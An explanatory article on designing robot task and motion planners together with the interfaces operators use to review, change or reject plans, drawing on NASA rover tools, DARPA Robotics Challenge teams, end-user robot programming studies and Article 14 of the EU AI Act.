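# Designing robot planners together with the interfaces through which operators judge and reject their plans

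## Robot plans and their review by an operator

A robot planner is software that takes a goal, a starting situation and a set of rules and produces a plan of actions for a robot to carry out. Space agencies use planners for Mars rovers, warehouse companies use them to coordinate fleets of small robots, and researchers have built them for inspection robots on offshore energy platforms. The planner produces the plan before the robot moves, so a person, called the operator, can review it first. During plan review, the operator can accept, change or reject the plan, and is responsible for what the robot then does.

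An operator's ability to catch errors in a plan depends on both the interface and the planner. If the planner returns only a list of motor commands, even a careful operator will spot few errors.

### What a planner takes in and gives out

Suppose a rover on Mars has from 10:00 to 14:00 to do three jobs: a measurement with its arm (60 minutes), a drive to a new site (90 minutes) and a panorama photograph (30 minutes). The panorama has to end by 13:30, in time for a radio pass, when the rover can send its data home. No two jobs may overlap. The planner returns this:

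| Start | End | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 11:00 | Arm measurement |
| 11:00 | 12:30 | Drive |
| 12:30 | 13:00 | Panorama |

Real rovers face scheduling problems of this kind, with many more activities. NASA's Perseverance now handles some of them itself on Mars, using an On Board Planner, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*.

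*Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support* (Kambhampati and Talamadupula, 2015) summarises the textbook picture, in which a planner needs an initial state, a set of non-negotiable goals and a complete model of the available actions. For the rover, the initial state is a parked vehicle at 10:00, the goals are to finish the three jobs, and the action model contains their durations. The planning model is the planner's whole formal description of the robot, its actions and the world. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. Here the constraints are the four-hour window, the 13:30 deadline and the ban on overlaps.

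Many planning models describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can start, and its effects, which hold afterwards. Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Generation for the Real World*, use the example of a robot that has to put a cube in a drawer. The preconditions for moving the cube into the drawer are that the drawer is open and the robot is holding the cube. The effect is that the cube is in the drawer and no longer on the table. The planner searches for a sequence in which each action's preconditions hold when it starts, and finds one with six steps: grasp the handle, open the drawer, release the handle, pick up the cube, move it, and place it. The order follows from the preconditions, so a programmer doesn't have to specify that the drawer must be opened first.

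A plan for several robots is longer but has the same form. In *An Integrated Framework for Remote Planning*, Carreno, Le Bras and colleagues built a system for ground robots and drones that inspect offshore platforms, and tested it mainly in simulation. Its model lists the waypoints on the platform and which of them connect, each robot's speed, battery charge and abilities, and the kinds of goal a user may set. Each line of the resulting plan gives a start time, an action, the robot or robots involved, the places and a duration. For example, one ground robot sets off at time 0, travels for about 115 time units and begins a 50-unit valve inspection on arrival.

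### Task plans and motion plans

All of these are task plans, which list what the robot does and when. They don't include the path that the robot's body follows, such as the movement of a wheel or an elbow. A motion plan gives that path.

A task plan is a sequence of discrete steps, while a motion plan is a continuous path. *A Task and Motion Planning Framework Using Iteratively Deepened AND/OR Graph Networks* (2025) defines a task plan as a sequence of actions *a*₀, …, *a*ₘ. Each action turns one state of the world into the next, *s*ᵢ₊₁ = γ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ), and the final state must satisfy the goal. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) treats the robot's posture as a single point in a "configuration space". This space has one dimension for each way the robot can move, so an arm with six joints needs six dimensions. A function *F* returns 1 for every posture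 that respects the constraints, which in the simplest case means touching nothing, and 0 for every other posture. The motion plan is a continuous path τ from the present posture to one that meets the goal, with *F*(τ(λ)) = 1 at every point λ along the way.

An operator can read a task plan as a list or a chart. A motion plan is a curve through six dimensions, which people can't read directly, so the operator needs an animation or a drawing of the path to judge it.

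The two levels of planning also depend on each other. In an example from Garrett and colleagues, a robot has to put a pot on a particular stove burner. A planner that ignores geometry might propose to pick up the pot and place it on the burner. If a kettle is already there, the pot can't be placed safely, and the planner has to add a step that moves the kettle. An operator who approved the two-step plan would not have approved that extra step. It therefore matters whether the motion planner has run before the operator gives a verdict.

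### Reviewing, steering and stopping

The planner can finish before anything moves because it searches inside its model, working out what each action would do there. The resulting plan is data that people can print, store, edit or run on a simulator. In December 2025, Perseverance made two drives, covering 456 metres in total, along routes planned by Anthropic's generative AI model Claude. NASA says its human rover planners normally do this job by hand. Claude wrote the commands in the rover's markup language, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The team ran the instructions on a detailed software copy of the rover before sending anything to Mars, as Space.com reported in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*.

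Many robots produce no plan for an operator to review. Alterovitz, Koenig and Likhachev noted in *Robot Planning in the Real World*, their summary of a 2013 workshop, that most commercially deployed robots had little or no planning ability. Factory arms repeated programmed motions, and surgeons steered surgical robots themselves. Other robots use reactive control, in which a simple rule drives the machine until a sensor reading triggers the next rule. An engineer can inspect the rules, but there is no list of the actions the robot will take. For newer systems, the survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes AI models that produce a structured plan for another component to carry out from models that output movements directly, which give an operator no task plan to read.

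An operator can also keep control through teleoperation, guiding the robot by hand and judging each movement while making it. This works well over short distances. Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues point out in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control* that the delay between sensing and acting can become too long for delicate work. On Mars, where a radio signal takes minutes to arrive, nobody can steer around a rock by joystick. Their system let control pass back and forth between the user and a robot arm. It had a planner interface for use before any task started, and an animated model of the arm that users could move to a position before moving the real one.

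The remaining option is to let the robot start and stop it if something goes wrong. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) calls this intervening, which means breaking into the automatic control loop to stop a task or take over by hand. Its simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button. The button works because the door moves slowly, the operator can see it, and a half-closed door does no harm, but none of these conditions holds for a rover that has driven into soft sand.

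Stopping a robot has one advantage over reviewing its plan, because the operator responds to what is actually happening instead of a prediction. Mengers and colleagues call the execution of plans brittle because a slipped grasp or a moved object can invalidate every step that follows. Review therefore cannot replace supervision. Carreno and colleagues provide for both by having the operator approve the plan and watch the mission, with the option to halt it and ask for a new plan.

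### The review loop

The idea of a person directing a machine without steering it comes from supervisory control, in which a computer handles the moment-to-moment control of a process and a human sets it up, watches it and adjusts it from time to time. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) credit the concept to a 1967 paper by Ferrell and Sheridan, and Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied it to remotely operated undersea vehicles and manipulators. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, the supervisor repeatedly plans, instructs the computer, monitors, intervenes and learns, so the human still does the planning. In the 1990s researchers, many of them funded by the US defence research agency ARPA, began to develop mixed-initiative planning, in which the person and the software can both propose and change parts of the plan. Kambhampati and Talamadupula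 recall that some of the early interest arose because planners were so slow that they needed human help with the search. Planners have since become much faster, but interest has revived because operators know things that the planning model lacks.

Modern plan review keeps the back-and-forth of mixed-initiative planning and ends it with a decision. It runs as a loop:

1. **Propose.** The planner returns a plan for the problem as it stands.
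2. **Show.** The interface displays the plan in a form that the operator can take in.
3. **Question.** The operator asks for details or reasons.
4. **Change or reject.** If something is wrong, the operator alters the plan or the problem, and the loop starts again with a new proposal.
5. **Execute.** Once the operator accepts, the robot receives the plan.

In the system that Carreno and colleagues built, the operator sees a chart of each robot's activities, a map that replays the planned movements, and curves that show how close the robots come to one another. The operator can also query details. If the plan does not suit the mission, the operator goes back to an editor and changes the robots, goals or preferences, and the planner runs again. Operators revise the plan only by changing these inputs, whereas other tools, including MAPGEN, which NASA built for its Mars rovers, let them edit the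 plan directly.

In *TRAINS-95*, Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) describe a prototype that planned train routes in conversation with a human manager. While designing it, they analysed an hour of recorded talk between pairs of people solving planning problems together. Of the utterances, 23 per cent suggested a course of action and 25 per cent evaluated or compared options. The count was informal and covered only that hour. Still, if two people of similar ability spend that much of their talk weighing options, a display with only an "accept" button leaves out a large part of the job.

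A plan should be executed only after someone deliberately approves it. *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2* (Tate, 1994) describes a planner in which the user and the software jointly add and relax constraints, with neither in charge during that work. Permission to execute is separate, and someone must give it explicitly for a named part of a named plan. Without that rule, a plan could be executed merely because nobody was still working on it.

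### A plan that meets every rule and is still wrong

The rover's plan passes every check that the planning model allows. The jobs run from 10:00 to 13:00, inside the window, and none overlap. The panorama ends at 13:00, half an hour before its deadline.

Suppose that the scientists wanted a panorama of the place where the arm took its measurement. The plan drives the rover away at 11:00 and takes the photograph at 12:30, so the pictures will show the wrong site. The software has made no error, because the model includes only the panorama's duration and deadline, not what it should show. The three jobs take three of the four available hours, and all six possible orders satisfy the rules. Three of those orders put the panorama after the drive, and the planner happened to return one of them. With the added constraint "panorama before drive", it could schedule the arm measurement at 10:00, the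 panorama at 11:00 and the drive at 11:30. This plan would take no longer and would give the scientists the picture they wanted.

Mengers and colleagues trace the underlying problem to a distinction the statistician Leonard Savage drew in 1954 between the "large world" in which people act and the "small worlds" of their models. A planner has to treat its small world as complete, but the model may leave something out, as with the panorama, or contain something false, such as a 90-minute estimate for a drive that takes two hours in sand. In simulations by Carreno and colleagues, wrong durations caused some missions to take a different time from the one planned.

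A better model is the right remedy when the rule is as simple as the panorama's, but Ferguson and colleagues doubted that it could ever be enough. Goals change during the work, and much of what a manager cares about is never written down. In one of their recorded sessions, the software warned that bad weather at Toledo would delay the trains by five hours, and the manager replied that this was fine. A few turns later, it warned of a delay at Cincinnati, and the manager chose another route. The manager gave no reason either time, and a planner could not have worked out from the model which delay was acceptable.

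So the operator has to judge the plan against what people want from the robot, which the planning model captures only in part. A plan is good or bad by that wider standard, the operator accepts or rejects it, and a review can therefore end in four ways:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good plan** | The robot does useful work. | The team loses time on a second plan, and perhaps the working window. |
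| **Bad plan** | The fault reaches the robot, and the rover photographs the wrong site. | The fault costs only planning time. This is a correct rejection. |

Rejecting a good plan and approving a bad one rarely do equal harm. If the operator rejects a good rover plan, the team may lose a morning's work, while a bad plan can lead to anything from a useless photograph to the loss of the rover. The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. An operator who approves everything will be right about every good plan, so the operator's record looks excellent when most plans are good. Correct rejection can be measured only on bad plans, so a high approval rate doesn't show how often the operator rejects them.

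The rover's plan lists times and activities but not sites. To reject it correctly, the operator has to notice that the panorama comes after the drive, work out that the rover will have moved by then, and know which site the scientists had in mind.

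## Why planner and interface have to be designed together

A designer could add a column for sites to the rover's plan, but the planner couldn't fill it because its model contained no sites. Much of what an operator needs during a review similarly depends on what the planner can supply. For example, operators of MAPGEN, the planning tool for NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers, rarely used its most powerful command, partly because it produced very full plans that they found hard to explain to their colleagues.

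### A new plan every Martian day

Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, and NASA wanted to send both rovers new commands every sol, the Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe the routine in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*. After receiving a rover's latest data, the ground team had 19.5 hours to plan its next sol and prepare the commands. Engineers checked the rover's condition, scientists chose what to observe, an operator used MAPGEN to turn the requests into a detailed plan, and other staff converted the approved plan into low-level commands.

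The scientists deliberately asked for more than the rover could do, because they knew only roughly what resources would be available and a short list might have left the rover idle. The operator therefore had to leave out some of their requests. The plan also had to obey the flight rules for running the rover and its instruments safely. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) reports that the mission had produced nearly two thousand plans with MAPGEN and its companion tools by 2006.

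Each plan had to pass an approval meeting, where one operator, the Tactical Activity Planner, presented the finished plan to scientists and mission specialists. They criticised it and, if all went well, accepted it with minor changes at most. The operator had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on its validity.

Plan review on this mission therefore had two stages. The operator judged the planner's output while assembling the plan, and the people at the meeting then judged the result, largely from the operator's explanation. A plan the operator could not explain would fare badly there, however many observations it contained.

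### An old editor and a new planner

The mission required MAPGEN's builders to keep an existing plan editor, APGEN, as the operators' interface. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the rovers, had used APGEN on several earlier missions. APGEN stored every activity at a fixed time and could simulate a plan to calculate its resource use. It could not represent constraints between activities, and although it could flag problems, it could not help repair them.

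The builders put EUROPA, a constraint-based planner from NASA's Ames Research Center, behind this editor. EUROPA treats the start and end of each activity as variables and links them with constraints. A camera heater that might run from 8:00 to 8:25 in APGEN can have a start *s* and an end *e* in EUROPA, with *e* − *s* = 25 minutes, and *s* can stay open within a range until someone fixes it. One EUROPA plan can therefore represent many timetables, whereas APGEN could show only one. MAPGEN displayed the timetable closest to what the operator had before the latest change.

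The two programs kept separate databases, and a synchroniser passed changes in both directions. Scientists set new constraints every day, for example that the rover should take two measurements within ten minutes of each other, but the old editor, APGEN, had no convenient way to enter them. The builders wrote a third program, the Constraint Editor, so operators edited activities in one tool and the relations between them in another.

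In return, the operators got a timeline that enforced the rules. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. When an operator dragged the picture towards 11:00 in MAPGEN, it stopped at the end of the permitted interval. An editor without enforcement would have let the operator put it at 11:00 and then shown a warning.

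### Three levels of automation

MAPGEN's users wanted to choose how much of the work to hand over, and the builders gave them three main commands. Requests not yet in the plan stayed in a holding area called the hopper, and the operator could move planned activities back there.

| Command | What the operator chose | What the planner chose |
|---|---|---|
| Plan everything | Nothing further: the planner worked from the requests and their priorities | Which observations to include, and when |
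| Plan selected goals | Which observations to add next | Where they would fit in the plan so far |
| Place one activity | An activity and its approximate time | A valid time as close as possible to the one requested |

Operators rarely used "plan everything", the function most people would expect from an automatic planner. Bresina and colleagues report that its plans were near-optimal in the number of science observations they contained. But the plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, which made them difficult to explain at the approval meeting. They also often did poorly on preferences that were missing from the planning model. Scientists had views on when observations should happen and which cuts would do the least harm. The team also cared about the pattern of resource use across the whole plan and how hard it would be to turn the plan into commands. The builders thought it infeasible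 to write all these preferences down in a form the planner could use.

Some of the difficulty in explaining plans may come from how such planners work. The rover must not drive while its arm is moving, so a planner has to put one of the two first, and often either order would be legal. The planner makes this ordering decision for convenience, so a scientist who asks why the drive comes first may be looking for a reason that does not exist.

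A better planning model would have helped with the missing preferences, but it would not necessarily have made the plans easier to explain. Some evidence suggests that understanding mattered separately. Using "plan selected goals" repeatedly gave operators a result similar to that of "plan everything", but they found it more intuitive, in part because they could adjust and understand the plan as it grew. The main difference seems to have been what the operator knew about the plan by the time of the meeting.

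The evidence is limited because Bresina and colleagues give no counts of how often operators used each command, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. But they had little reason to invent their report that users had passed over the most advanced function of the researchers' own system. In early user tests, operators had also found a fully automatic plan too difficult to analyse, especially in the time they had.

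The three-job rover from the previous section shows how building a plan in steps can help the operator. An operator who receives the finished timetable sees three rows that satisfy every rule. If the operator instead places the arm measurement and the drive first, and then adds the panorama, they see it scheduled after the drive. They have only one new item to check and are more likely to ask which site the picture will show.

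### What the operators' work required of the algorithm

Much of the work needed to let operators build a plan in steps was in the planner rather than the interface. Planning algorithms commonly search by backtracking, making one choice after another and returning to an earlier choice when they reach a dead end. This is simplest when the algorithm makes all the choices. An operator who moves an activity by hand introduces a decision that the search did not make and may not be able to accommodate. EUROPA also could not draw inferences from a plan that contained a contradiction, so the builders had to add a procedure that adjusted the plan after a user's change until it was consistent again.

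The planner also had to answer quickly. A planning algorithm is complete if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists, but a complete search can take far longer than an operator can wait. MAPGEN limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority, and left out any activity it couldn't place within that limit. Ai-Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this sacrificed completeness.

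A complete planner leaves out an observation only if it doesn't fit alongside the others. With this shortcut, MAPGEN could also leave one out because its search stopped too early. An operator who didn't know about the shortcut could wrongly tell a scientist that the observation was impossible.

Finally, the operator needed a usable plan at almost any moment, because the meeting could not be delayed while the planner searched. Each use of "plan selected goals" ended with a plan that satisfied all the current constraints. If time ran out with a few requests still in the hopper, the operator could present a plan with fewer activities. Operators also disliked seeing familiar activities move around, so the planner tried to keep each new plan close to the last one.

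MAPGEN's planner did not fit the operators' work in three ways that a redesigned screen could not have fixed without changes to the planner. First, it always kept the plan consistent, but operators sometimes wanted to work for a while with a plan that broke a rule. The team designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never had the chance to build it. Second, scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing, because the planner accepted only hard limits. Third, when the planner rejected an activity, the conflict set behind the rejection could contain hundreds of constraints, far too many for an operator in a hurry.

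### What NASA changed afterwards

NASA's next set of tools is more direct evidence of the connection. Aghevli and colleagues describe how specialists in human-computer interaction studied the rover team's work for ninety days, then built a prototype for later missions so they could get users' reactions before anyone implemented the new system. The specialists also met weekly with mission staff, software engineers and planning experts to decide which features to build.

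The new design gave operators almost complete control over the timeline and gave the planner an advisory role. The planner lists the rules that a plan breaks and tries to explain the cause. It repairs the plan only when the operator selects "Fix Violations", and it marks every activity it moves so that the operator can undo the change. The team tolerated broken rules because mission staff sometimes relax a rule for special circumstances and planning models contain bugs, so the plan that people want may violate the model's rules. According to Aghevli and colleagues, this new role required changes to the planning model, the algorithms and the way the software set up each planning problem.

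NASA nevertheless made the planner a more separate piece of software. The new version, Europa 2, ran as a service that other programs could call through a small set of commands. Its developers expected their displays to work with any other planner that supported the same commands. For the Phoenix lander, they added Europa 2 late and without a model of the spacecraft, mainly to check and repair the timing of activities.

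The planner and interface can be separate programs built by separate teams, but their designers must decide together what the planner has to do for the operator: report which rules a plan breaks, show how far an activity can move, suspend a rule, and suggest a repair. NASA drew up its list after watching operators at work. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that the experience also influenced M-SLICE, the ground system planned for the later Mars Science Laboratory rover.

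### Outside the rover missions

Few planning projects have had this much contact with their users. In June 2017 the main academic conference on automated planning held its first workshop on user interfaces, with participants from government, industry and universities. The organisers, Freedman, Chakraborti and colleagues, wrote in their summary, *User Interfaces and Scheduling and Planning*, "Rarely does our community build UIs for our systems". When planning researchers did build one, it was typically for their own use. With some exceptions, people used text files to enter the planner's knowledge and read its plans.

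Freedman and Frank (2017), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on User Interfaces and Scheduling and Planning*, suggest that a lack of good interfaces may be one reason organisations overlook planners where they would be useful. They do not test this suggestion.

The summary of the workshop's panel discussion gives a reason for researchers not to leave the display to somebody else. Real systems have to replan, people will want some explanation of the new plan, and that explanation may have to expose design decisions deep inside the algorithm. One of the invited talks listed things an interface should offer, such as several plans to choose from and the option of accepting only part of a plan. Both depend on the planner as well as the display. To let an operator accept the first half of a plan, for instance, the planner must be able to keep that half fixed and find a new second half that fits it.

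A speaker who had built planners for paying clients described a different obstacle, which is that the client usually already has a display with its own symbols, layout and colours, some of which have very specific meanings. That display may not be able to redraw a plan after the planner changes it, or to show an explanation at all. The planner's developers then have to work with an interface they cannot redesign, as MAPGEN's builders did with APGEN.

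The panel recommended a team that combines algorithm developers and system engineers with specialists who can represent the customer and run usability tests, all under a project manager. Practice at the time seems to have been far from this. Of the eight pieces of work presented at the workshop and compared in its summary, only one, a decision-support tool called RADAR, involved a person in generating the plan.

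The panel's verdict is the judgement of experienced people in 2017, and nobody at the workshop counted how many planners had interfaces. Still, they were planning researchers criticizing their own field. On this evidence, it would be wrong to claim that people generally design planners and interfaces together, but the claim that they should has better support.

### An operator as part of the motion planner

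Contests gave some robotics teams a strong reason to think about operators early. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US defence research agency ran to encourage development of disaster-response robots, required teams to remotely control a robot as it opened a door, turned a valve or climbed stairs. The organisers sometimes restricted the communication link to encourage the robots to work partly on their own.

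The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team entered Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics. The team first adapted an interface that developers on an earlier driverless-car project had built for watching a robot rather than directing one. The operator had to hide the laser scan of the surroundings by hand before examining a proposed movement. For the finals in June 2015, the team replaced this interface with a new one, Director, and kept most of the surrounding system. In *Director*, Marion, Fallon and colleagues describe how the new interface worked.

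Director divides a task into steps, some of which are decisions by the operator. To pick up a drill, the software first fits a model of the drill to the sensor data, and the operator approves or corrects the fit. The software then plans the arm's reach. The operator sees an animation of the planned movement and chooses "accept" or "reject". If the operator accepts, the robot carries out the movement and closes its gripper. A rejection pauses the sequence so that the operator can make a correction.

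The operator's presence also changed the planning algorithm. MIT's motion planner could search for paths that avoided collisions, but the search took 10 to 60 seconds, needed an obstacle model built from sensor data, and sometimes returned awkward movements. Collisions were rare in the contest's tasks, so the team removed the collision constraints and relied on the operator to spot collisions by eye. The planner still enforced its balance constraints.

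MIT thus moved a safety check from the software to the operator. This made sense for a trained operator who was watching closely and doing tasks with few obstacles. But an operator who clicked "accept" out of habit would have skipped the team's main protection against planned collisions, and nothing about the button would have shown this.

Over the two days of the finals, four failures interrupted the automatic task sequences, and the operators detected all four. One of them shows that approving steps one at a time gives operators little help in noticing a missing step. After Atlas had driven a vehicle on the first day, the software should have switched off the controller that worked the throttle through the robot's ankle, but the sequence lacked that step. The operators noticed that the foot was in the wrong position and tried to correct it manually, but Atlas fell when it tried to stand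 up. The team added the step overnight, and the robot got out of the vehicle without trouble on the second day.

MIT also tested the interface in its laboratory, where one operator turned a valve ten times with each of four versions, ranging from manual control to the full automatic sequence with supervision. The more automated versions were faster, and times varied most under manual control. The trials measured speed, so they don't show whether the operator would have rejected a bad plan.

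### Observable, predictable, directable

A rival team in an earlier, simulated round of the same challenge used an explicit design method. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) start from how a person and a robot depend on each other during a task, and derive three requirements. *Observability* means that each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. *Predictability* means that each can foresee the other's actions well enough to rely on them. *Directability* means that each can influence what the other does. They argue that these requirements should shape both the operator's interface and the robot's autonomous abilities.

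The method begins with a table in which the designers list the abilities that each part of a task needs, then judge how well the robot and the person can each supply them and whether the other could help. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) did this for picking up a hose. Recognising the hose was easy for a person and hard to automate reliably, so the team left it to the operator and spent its time on other problems. The network had a delay of at least half a second, so an operator could do little to help the robot balance, and the walking algorithm had to be reliable.

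The team's attempt to automate the grasp illustrates all three requirements. They recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it. The robot could not check its own grip, and the operator could not check it either because the script ran without stopping. After many failures, the team changed the script to run one step at a time and displayed each movement in advance. The operator could then verify the grip, but could respond to a bad step only by aborting and writing a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

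In five runs of the hose task at the contest, the team used 50 scripts with that version, and only half ran without intervention. Operators made an average of seven corrections per run, which would have been impossible if they could only accept or reject whole scripts. Eight scripts still failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered each time.

IHMC won the round with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and MIT with 34. The result is encouraging for the method but doesn't isolate its effect, because the teams differed in their walking software, staff and much else. Johnson and colleagues were also reporting on their own entry. The history of the script is stronger evidence, since the same team, working on the same task, found that the operator needed to be able to change the plan as well as see it.

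### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law imposes a similar design duty. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to understand what it can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

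The duty applies to the design of the system as a whole, so an "accept" button on a planner whose plans nobody can interpret would be a poor way to meet it. Article 14 does not specify the form of a plan, a response time or a minimum rate at which overseers should catch errors. MAPGEN's operators were always free to refuse the output of "plan everything", and they could read every line of it. But the article does not settle whether people who can read a plan but struggle to explain it are interpreting it correctly.

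Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed that date through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary from 29 July, reports that the amendments are in force and that the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will take effect on 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 14 is in section 2. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. Article 14 will apply to a robot planner only if the Act classes the system as high-risk, and many planners will not be in that class.

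## Showing the plan before the robot moves

The rover's timetable gave the operator no sign that the panorama would show the wrong site. If the planning model included the sites, a map could show the rover driving to a second one before taking the photograph, and a scientist would probably object. The common forms of display differ in what they need from the planner and in the faults they reveal:

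| Display | What it needs | Faults an operator can see | Faults that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline with resource curves | Start and duration of each action; predicted use of battery or power | Idle robots, late jobs, a battery that runs low | Wrong places, collisions |
| Route on a map | Coordinates, and each robot's position over time | Wrong sites, detours, robots that come too close | Arm movements, failed grasps |
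| Step list at two levels | Links from each step to its smaller steps, with their settings | Missing steps, wrong order, wrong object | Whether a coordinate is the right one |
| Virtual robot on its path | The position of every joint over time; a model of the surroundings | Collisions, awkward movements | Slips and spills; collisions with objects missing from the model |
| Physics simulation | All of that, plus weights, friction and the robot's controller | Dropped, tipped or misplaced objects | Differences between the simulation and the world |

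### Timelines and maps

A timeline shows each action as a bar whose length represents its duration. Any planner that schedules actions produces the data for one. Carreno and colleagues drew the timeline for their offshore robots directly from the planner's list of actions. Their timeline groups the bars by robot and connects the bars for actions that two robots must carry out together, such as when one handles an object and the other records it.

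A resource curve plots a predicted quantity, such as battery charge, against the same time axis. The display also has to mark how low the curve may go, because otherwise the operator cannot easily tell whether a drop to 35 per cent, for example, is acceptable. In the offshore simulations, a ground robot's battery lasted about five hours and took about two hours to recharge, and missions went best when the robot recharged at 40 per cent. Missions took much longer with a threshold of 60 per cent, and the planner could not solve all of them with a threshold of 20 or 30 per cent.

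*Actor-Focused Interactive Visualization for AI Planning* (Dias Cantareira, Canal and Borgo, 2022) replaces the bars, which don't show what an action is for, with round symbols. Each symbol has a ring in the colours of the goals that its action helps to achieve. For every action and goal, the software runs the planner twice, once from the state of the world after the action and once from the same state without the action's effects. The planner needs a further time *c* to reach the goal from the first state and *c*′ from the second, so *c*′ − *c* estimates how much closer the action has brought the goal.

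In one plan for two office robots, two uncoloured symbols marked where a robot left a kitchen shelf and then returned to it for no purpose. This happened because someone had run the planner with the wrong settings. On a plain bar chart, the movements would have looked like two ordinary trips.

Dias Cantareira and colleagues also used still images to compare their display with a bar chart in a study of 39 people. Participants put the goals in the right order 79 per cent of the time with the new display and 76 per cent with the bar chart. They took about 12 per cent longer with the new display, but 69 per cent found it more useful. The researchers did not ask participants to find a faulty plan.

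Carreno and colleagues linked their timeline to a map, so that scrolling through the timeline moves the robots on the map. The map shows the platform from above, with each robot's height in a strip at the side. The curves, one per robot, show how close the robots come to one another. They are meant for emergencies, when there is little time to watch a replay. The plan doesn't include each robot's position at every moment, so the software estimates extra positions every 20 time units. An operator can use these views to spot two robots heading for the same walkway, but should not rely on them to judge whether there is room to pass.

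### Polaris and its Plan Visualizer

Displays matter more when the operator has specified only the goals and the planner has chosen all the actions. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) describes Polaris, a tablet program that works this way. In its example, a caregiver wants a robot to bring lunch to a resident of a care home. The caregiver draws one checkpoint with the goal that the resident knows lunch is coming, and a second with the goal that a full tray is on the resident's table. A condition between them makes the robot wait until the resident acknowledges the message. Another branch sends the robot home if someone dismisses it.

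The planner fills in the trips, the tray and the food, and the caregiver opens the Plan Visualizer to see the result. The visualizer lays out the actions from left to right over a labelled map. Where the plan branches, the display stops and the caregiver chooses a condition from a menu to see what follows. Tapping an action shows the predicted state of the world after it, so the planner has to supply those states as well as the actions.

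Porfirio and colleagues tested Polaris with 32 people, 17 with the Plan Visualizer and 15 without it. Each had ten minutes to program a robot to bring a dirty cup and plate to the sink area and put them in a cupboard once they were clean. The participants washed the dishes themselves, so the program had to make the robot wait until the dishes were on the drying rack. If a participant forgot that condition, the robot would look for the dishes on the countertop and halt when it couldn't find them.

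People who had the Plan Visualizer produced plans that left significantly less work for a person to do (*p* = 0.017). No other difference between the groups was significant, although most favoured the Plan Visualizer. Eight of the 17 people with it produced a correct or nearly correct plan, compared with six of the 15 without it.

Part of the explanation may be that some people hardly used the display. Eight participants used it to check or correct their work, and their plans could achieve an average of 3.6 of the task's four objectives. Four others never opened it or didn't interact with it, and averaged 0.75. Two more relied on it heavily but could not fix their errors, and averaged 0.5. The gap between the first two groups doesn't prove that the display made the difference, since people who understood the task better may also have been more inclined to check their plans. Porfirio and colleagues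 recommend that such tools automatically show feedback as soon as the program changes.

Polaris converts each action on the screen into the goal of achieving its effect, and the robot makes a new plan for that goal when it gets there rather than replaying the action. This helps if a cup has moved slightly, but the user has reviewed the intended result of each step and not necessarily how the robot will achieve it.

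### SHRIMP, from request to execution

Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, combined a step list with a physics simulation. Their system is for people without robotics training who want a two-armed robot to do jobs at a table. A user works through it as follows:

1. A camera locates the objects on the table, and the software places copies of them in the simulation.
2. The user types a request, such as to clear the table by putting everything in a box.
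3. A language model writes a plan from a fixed set of actions. The software checks it and repairs some faults itself, for example by raising an arm's path to clear an obstacle.
4. The user runs the whole plan in simulation, then selects individual steps to watch them again.
5. To change the plan, the user rewrites the request, adds or reorders steps, or edits a setting such as the position of a cup. A red arrow in the simulation marks the position during editing.
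6. The new version joins a history of plans, so the user can return to an older one. Once satisfied, the user runs the plan on the real robot.

The list has two levels. At the upper level, "pick and place" is a single step with an arm, an object and a destination. It expands into nine smaller steps, in which the arm moves, the gripper closes, the arm moves again and the gripper opens. An operator can see from the upper level that the robot will move the wrong cup, but has to look at the lower level to find out why the gripper misses the cup.

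The simulation can show faults that neither level can. If the robot releases a bowl over the edge of a bin, the list will contain the same "release" step whether the bowl falls in or out. An animation of only the arm's path would not show where the bowl would land either, but a simulation with gravity and contact can. NASA's team similarly used simulation to check the Mars drives that Claude had planned.

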